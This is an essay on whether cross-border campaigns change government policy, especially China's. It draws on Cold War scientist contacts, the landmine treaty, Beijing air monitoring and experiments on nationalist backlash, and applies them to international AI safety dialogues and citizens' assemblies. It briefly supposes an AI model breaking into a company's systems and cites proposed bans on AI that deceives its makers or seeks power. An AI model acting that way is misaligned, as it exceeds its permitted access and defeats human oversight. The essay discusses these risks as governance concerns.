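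In 1986 an American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to install earthquake sensors near the main Soviet nuclear test site. This weakened the American argument that Moscow would never allow anyone to check compliance with a test ban.

Evangelista thinks these contacts influenced both the halt and its extensions. The halt was a real change, but it ended in February 1987, when the Soviet Union resumed testing. His explanation for the scientists' influence, which may also apply to China, is that outsiders in a centralised system rarely reach the leaders but need to persuade very few people. When Soviet politics became more open, the scientists' opponents got a hearing too. The scientists' influence also depended on a new leader, Gorbachev, who was looking for ideas. Velikhov might have achieved little under earlier leaders.

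The landmine campaign had far more public support. Six organisations founded it in 1992, and 122 countries signed the treaty in December 1997. Landmines fit Keck and Sikkink's first condition almost perfectly, since anyone who sees a child with a missing leg understands the harm. The United States and China did not join the treaty, but both had begun restricting their mine exports before it was signed. The campaign may have contributed to those restrictions.

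The landmine treaty helped people in Cambodia and Mozambique, whose governments joined, even though the United States and China did not. An AI treaty without those two countries would not cover most developers of frontier models. Members may also leave. In 2025, five European countries, including Poland and Finland, decided to leave the landmine treaty because of the threat from Russia.

In 2008 the American embassy in Beijing put an air monitor on its roof, and it later posted hourly readings of fine particles on Twitter. The readings were meant for Americans in the city and were not part of a campaign. China blocked Twitter, but people copied the readings to Chinese sites. The official air index covered only larger particles and often rated the air much cleaner than it looked. In 2011 the property developer Pan Shiyi asked his millions of followers on Weibo whether China should measure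 fine particles, and nearly all who voted said yes.

Beijing began publishing its own fine-particle readings in January 2012, and China issued a national standard in February. In June, a deputy environment minister told foreign embassies to stop publishing their readings. Ordinary people probably had more influence here than in the other Chinese case, because they could compare the embassy's readings with what they saw from their windows. Nobody can check an AI model's ability to escape human control this way, but foreign tests of Chinese models might still have a similar effect if Chinese readers trusted them.

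The direct effect on pollution may have been small. In 2022 the economists Akshaya Jha and Andrea La Nauze reported that fine-particle pollution fell by about 2 to 4 micrograms per cubic metre in cities where American embassies had begun publishing readings. By comparison, Beijing's average in 2013 was about 90.

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos. Within a day or so, more than 100 Chinese scientists had signed a statement calling the experiment "crazy", and foreign scientists condemned it at a conference in Hong Kong that week. China already had guidelines against such experiments, but they carried no criminal penalties. In 2019 a court sentenced He to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally. Since March 2021, anyone who implants an edited embryo in China can face up to seven years in prison.

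The foreign reaction is hard to separate from the Chinese one. Chinese scientists feared for their reputation abroad, so foreign opinion may have mattered mainly through them. Both groups were reacting to something that had already happened, whereas scientists who warn about a future AI catastrophe have no such event to point to. By the time they do, it may be too late to make rules.

### The campaigns nobody remembers

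These cases are famous partly because something changed, which makes campaigns across borders look more effective than they are. Suppose that 100 campaigns try to influence a foreign government and ten succeed. Historians write about eight of the successes and only four of the 90 failures. A reader who knows just those 12 cases will see a success rate of

8/12 = 67%,

when the true rate is 10%.

Failures with similar methods are easy to find. Soviet and Western scientists also met to discuss biological weapons, while the Soviet Union secretly ran an enormous programme to make them. The Chinese writer Liu Xiaobo won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2010 while in prison. Governments and campaigners around the world called for his release, but he died in custody in 2017.

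Many campaigns have had mixed results. In 2015 China arrested several feminist activists and released them on bail after about a month of international protest. *Citizens and Condemnation* (Gruffydd-Jones, 2018) suggests that concern about foreign reactions may have influenced the release. Less than a year later, the authorities forced a well-known women's legal centre in Beijing to close.

Even a complete list of campaigns would not show how much foreign pressure contributed. If governments changed policy in 10% of cases with foreign pressure and in 8% of similar cases without it, the pressure would account for only one in five of the successes in the first group. Campaigners may also choose governments that already seem likely to change policy.

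Studies of many countries avoid some of these problems. *When Is the Pen Truly Mighty?* (2012) looked at international criticism of human rights abuses under different kinds of government. It argues that such criticism is less likely to change rulers' behaviour when they face opposition parties and a fairly free press. Autocrats may respond more because their citizens otherwise hear little criticism. That would give foreign critics of China some hope, but only if their criticism reaches Chinese citizens and persuades them.

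### When criticism backfires

Gruffydd-Jones tested that assumption with 1,200 Chinese internet users in February 2016. Participants said how far they agreed that women's rights in China were not good enough. One group read nothing before answering. The others were randomly assigned to read that a spokeswoman for either the United States or the African Union had criticised the state of women's rights in China and told the government to improve them.

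American criticism lowered agreement by about 6.6 percentage points and willingness to sign a petition for better women's rights by 7.7 points. The same words from the African Union had no clear effect. The backlash was stronger among people with more national pride and those who distrusted American policy towards China. People who liked the United States in general reacted at least as strongly as those who didn't.

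The effect of American criticism disappeared when the spokeswoman blamed only the Chinese government and not the Chinese people. This suggests that respondents had been defending their country more than the Communist Party. But everyone who had read the criticism was shown the sentence blaming only the government at the end of the survey and then answered the question again, so the backlash might have faded by then anyway.

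In normal life, people can also ignore foreign criticism. In a second experiment, Gruffydd-Jones (2026), in *Who Reads Criticism Matters*, asked 1,163 Chinese internet users in June 2021 which of three articles they would like to read. About a third chose one about American criticism of China's response to COVID-19. The others chose a story about vaccines for foreign students or one about monster films. About half of the participants, selected at random regardless of their choice, then read the criticism, and the rest read about the films.

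| Effect of reading the criticism (percentage points) | People who had chosen another article |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the central government | +3.0 |
| Satisfaction with local government | +4.8 |
| Belief that China is the best country in the world | +3.2 |
| Belief that China is democratic | +5.2 |

Among people who had chosen to read the criticism, who tended to be less nationalist, almost all the effects were below one point. Neither group changed its opinion of China's COVID-19 policies much, perhaps because people had already made up their minds from experience. Oddly, those who had wanted to avoid the criticism also became 5 to 6 points more willing to support an independent inquiry into China's early handling of the virus. Gruffydd-Jones suggests some of them may have expected an inquiry to clear their government.

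The reach of the criticism therefore matters a lot. If it raises satisfaction with the government by 3 points among the two-thirds who would avoid it, and has no effect on the rest, an experiment that makes everyone read it will find an average of

2/3 × 3 + 1/3 × 0 = 2 points.

A small campaign that reaches only interested readers would cause almost no backlash. State media can create a backlash by putting the same criticism on the front page, and they sometimes do. In his earlier study, Gruffydd-Jones found that between 1979 and 2011 the People's Daily reported at least 228 cases of foreign human rights pressure, most of it from the United States.

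These numbers are somewhat uncertain. Everyone in the second experiment saw the critical headline while choosing an article, so the experiment probably understated the backlash. Both samples were younger, more urban or better educated than the country's population. Gueorguiev reaches a similarly moderate conclusion in *Understanding Hawkishness in Chinese Public Opinion*, finding that Chinese internet users get angry at criticism based on values but are unlikely to change their views of relations with the United States. He suggests that Americans who want to persuade China should talk about the economic and reputational risks it faces instead of its moral duties.

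Trade restrictions can provoke a reaction too. *Public responses to foreign protectionism* (2023) reports three survey experiments in which American trade barriers reduced Chinese people's support for trade. Parallel experiments on technology cooperation gave the same result. Some respondents wanted to retaliate against the United States in particular, while others became less keen on trade with anyone. Chip controls might therefore make the Chinese public less willing to cooperate on AI safety, though nobody seems to have tested this.

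Chinese propaganda about America could backfire. Gruffydd-Jones (2025) argues in *Call Me By Your Name* that when Chinese media report racial discrimination in the United States, they may draw attention to rights that censors usually keep out of the news. Similarly, a Chinese article about an American model that broke into a company's systems could lead readers to wonder about Chinese models. A foreigner who writes about such an incident as a shared danger may also cause less offence than one who accuses China of recklessness. Both points about AI are so far only guesses from experiments on women's rights and a virus.

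### Scientists' dialogues on AI

The closest AI equivalent to the contacts between Soviet and American scientists is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings that Andrew Yao started in 2023 with the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu. Five meetings had taken place by mid-2026, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

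| Meeting | What the scientists asked for |
|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | Joint action on safety research and regulation |
| Beijing, March 2024 | A ban on AI that can copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power, deceive its makers, or help people build weapons of mass destruction |
| Venice, September 2024 | International agreements and institutions for AI emergencies |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Limits that outsiders can verify, with an international body to coordinate standards |
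| London, April 2026 | Joint efforts against AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological weapons |

The group has access to influential people in China. International Dialogues on AI Safety's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* says that participants met senior Chinese officials and company leaders after the Beijing and Shanghai meetings, and that the officials in Beijing were enthusiastic about the proposed ban. This is the organisers' account, and officials can be polite about proposals they don't intend to adopt. The head of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI and ByteDance's head of research both signed the Beijing statement.

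Some Chinese experts can reach the country's top leaders. According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, Zheng Nanning briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025 and warned at a Shanghai conference that July about losing control of AI that improves itself. The British-Canadian scientist Geoffrey Hinton also discussed AI safety privately with Chinese officials around that time.

The London statement is the most specific. Its signatories warned that groups with very few resources would gain some of the cyberattack abilities of states within a year. They wanted governments and developers to agree on levels of ability at which a model must be tested before release, and to put these levels into a legal agreement. They said the United States and China had a particular responsibility to coordinate. *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (Institute for AI Industry Research, Tsinghua University,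 2026) gives the full text in both languages.

Even scientists on friendly terms struggled to produce identical texts in English and Chinese. The English version of their appeal says that trillions of dollars and millions of lives are at stake, while the Chinese version says hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. Such a difference could matter in a treaty, though it hardly matters in an appeal.

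Influence can also run from China to America. On 30 April 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese experts, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi, to speak at a public meeting on Capitol Hill with two researchers from North American universities. *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026), from Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, reports that Xue proposed "safe zones" where American and Chinese researchers could work together on AI safety. Americans who want such cooperation could ask their own senators to support it, which is easier than persuading anyone in Beijing.

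Singer and colleagues think that Chinese experts' participation in international meetings and statements made AI safety a more legitimate policy issue in China, and so helped bring about CnAISDA. As of June 2025, however, the association's work abroad had not led to substantial domestic safety policies.

Official language has moved further. In July 2026 Xi Jinping mentioned the danger of losing control of AI in a public speech at the World AI Conference. Contributors to DigiChina called this his first known reference to loss-of-control risks specific to AI, although he had given Party leaders a similar warning earlier that year. They doubted he meant exactly what AI safety researchers mean by loss of control. A Party journal had just used a broader idea of human control that included preserving people's own judgement and power.

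*Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes the American and Chinese plan for an AI incident channel, which resembles the emergency arrangements that the Venice group had proposed two years earlier. The scientists may have helped make the idea familiar. But the United States and the Soviet Union had set up a crisis hotline in 1963, so officials could easily have thought of it without the Venice meeting.

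### The statement on superintelligence

Signatures are even harder to link to policy. On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it would be safe. Almost 65,000 people had signed by the institute's next newsletter, including eight Nobel laureates. The Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures* names Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin among the Chinese signatories.

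Yao's signature is probably more informative than an ordinary American supporter's, because he has official positions to lose. It suggests that a prominent scientist in China can support such a ban without ruining his career, but it is weak evidence of what the Chinese public wants. More than a year later, neither China nor the United States had adopted the ban, and companies in both countries were still building more capable models.

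MIRI is an American institute that wants to stop the race to superintelligence. Its *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) lists warnings from Chinese officials and experts, which campaigners can use to answer Americans who think nobody in China cares about the danger. But someone could compile an equally long list of American warnings, and American companies have continued the race despite them.

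### Assemblies of citizens from many countries

Nearly everyone in the dialogues is an expert. A citizens' assembly instead brings together ordinary people, usually chosen by lottery, who hear evidence and make recommendations. In *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, Patel and Wilson (2025) argue that a permanent global assembly could bring the public into a debate that companies and governments dominate.

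A recent assembly on food and climate shows how this might work. Bürgerrat's *Climate and food from a global perspective* explains that an algorithm picked points on a world map, with more points in regions with more people. Local organisations then looked for participants near those points, and a final selection left 105 members. They met online for 14 three-hour sessions between January and March 2026. The members came from more than 60 countries, according to Global Citizens' Assembly's *Global assemblies*.

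An AI assembly of that size would have about 18 members from China and four from the United States if it matched the world's population. That would give Chinese citizens a much bigger voice than they have in most discussions of AI risk. But they would speak on camera in front of strangers, so those who disagreed with their government might keep quiet.

The choice of subject could affect the result just as much. In *World citizen assembly about AI announcement*, the organiser did not expect AI safety to come up as a concern in most assemblies outside a few countries. Members may worry about it more if experts bring it up, but may otherwise spend most of their time on jobs, scams and access to the technology.

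A coalition that began at the 2025 AI summit in Paris had a larger plan and wanted to involve 10,000 people from more than 100 countries by the end of 2026, according to Democracy Without Borders. In March 2026 another group discussed adding a citizens' track to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance (Connected by Data's *How can the voices of affected communities be placed more central* (2026)). The UN was already taking written opinions and received more than 1,500 in six months. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that most non-governmental groups ranked safety first, while governments gave top priority to helping countries build their own AI abilities.

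Those submissions came from people and organisations that chose to write, so they don't represent the public. An assembly chosen by lottery would be more representative, but no government would have to follow its advice. Its organisers could improve the chance that governments act on the advice by getting a few of them to promise, before the members meet, that they will reply publicly. Friendly governments, such as those of France or Canada, would be the easiest to persuade but the least able to change what American and Chinese developers do.
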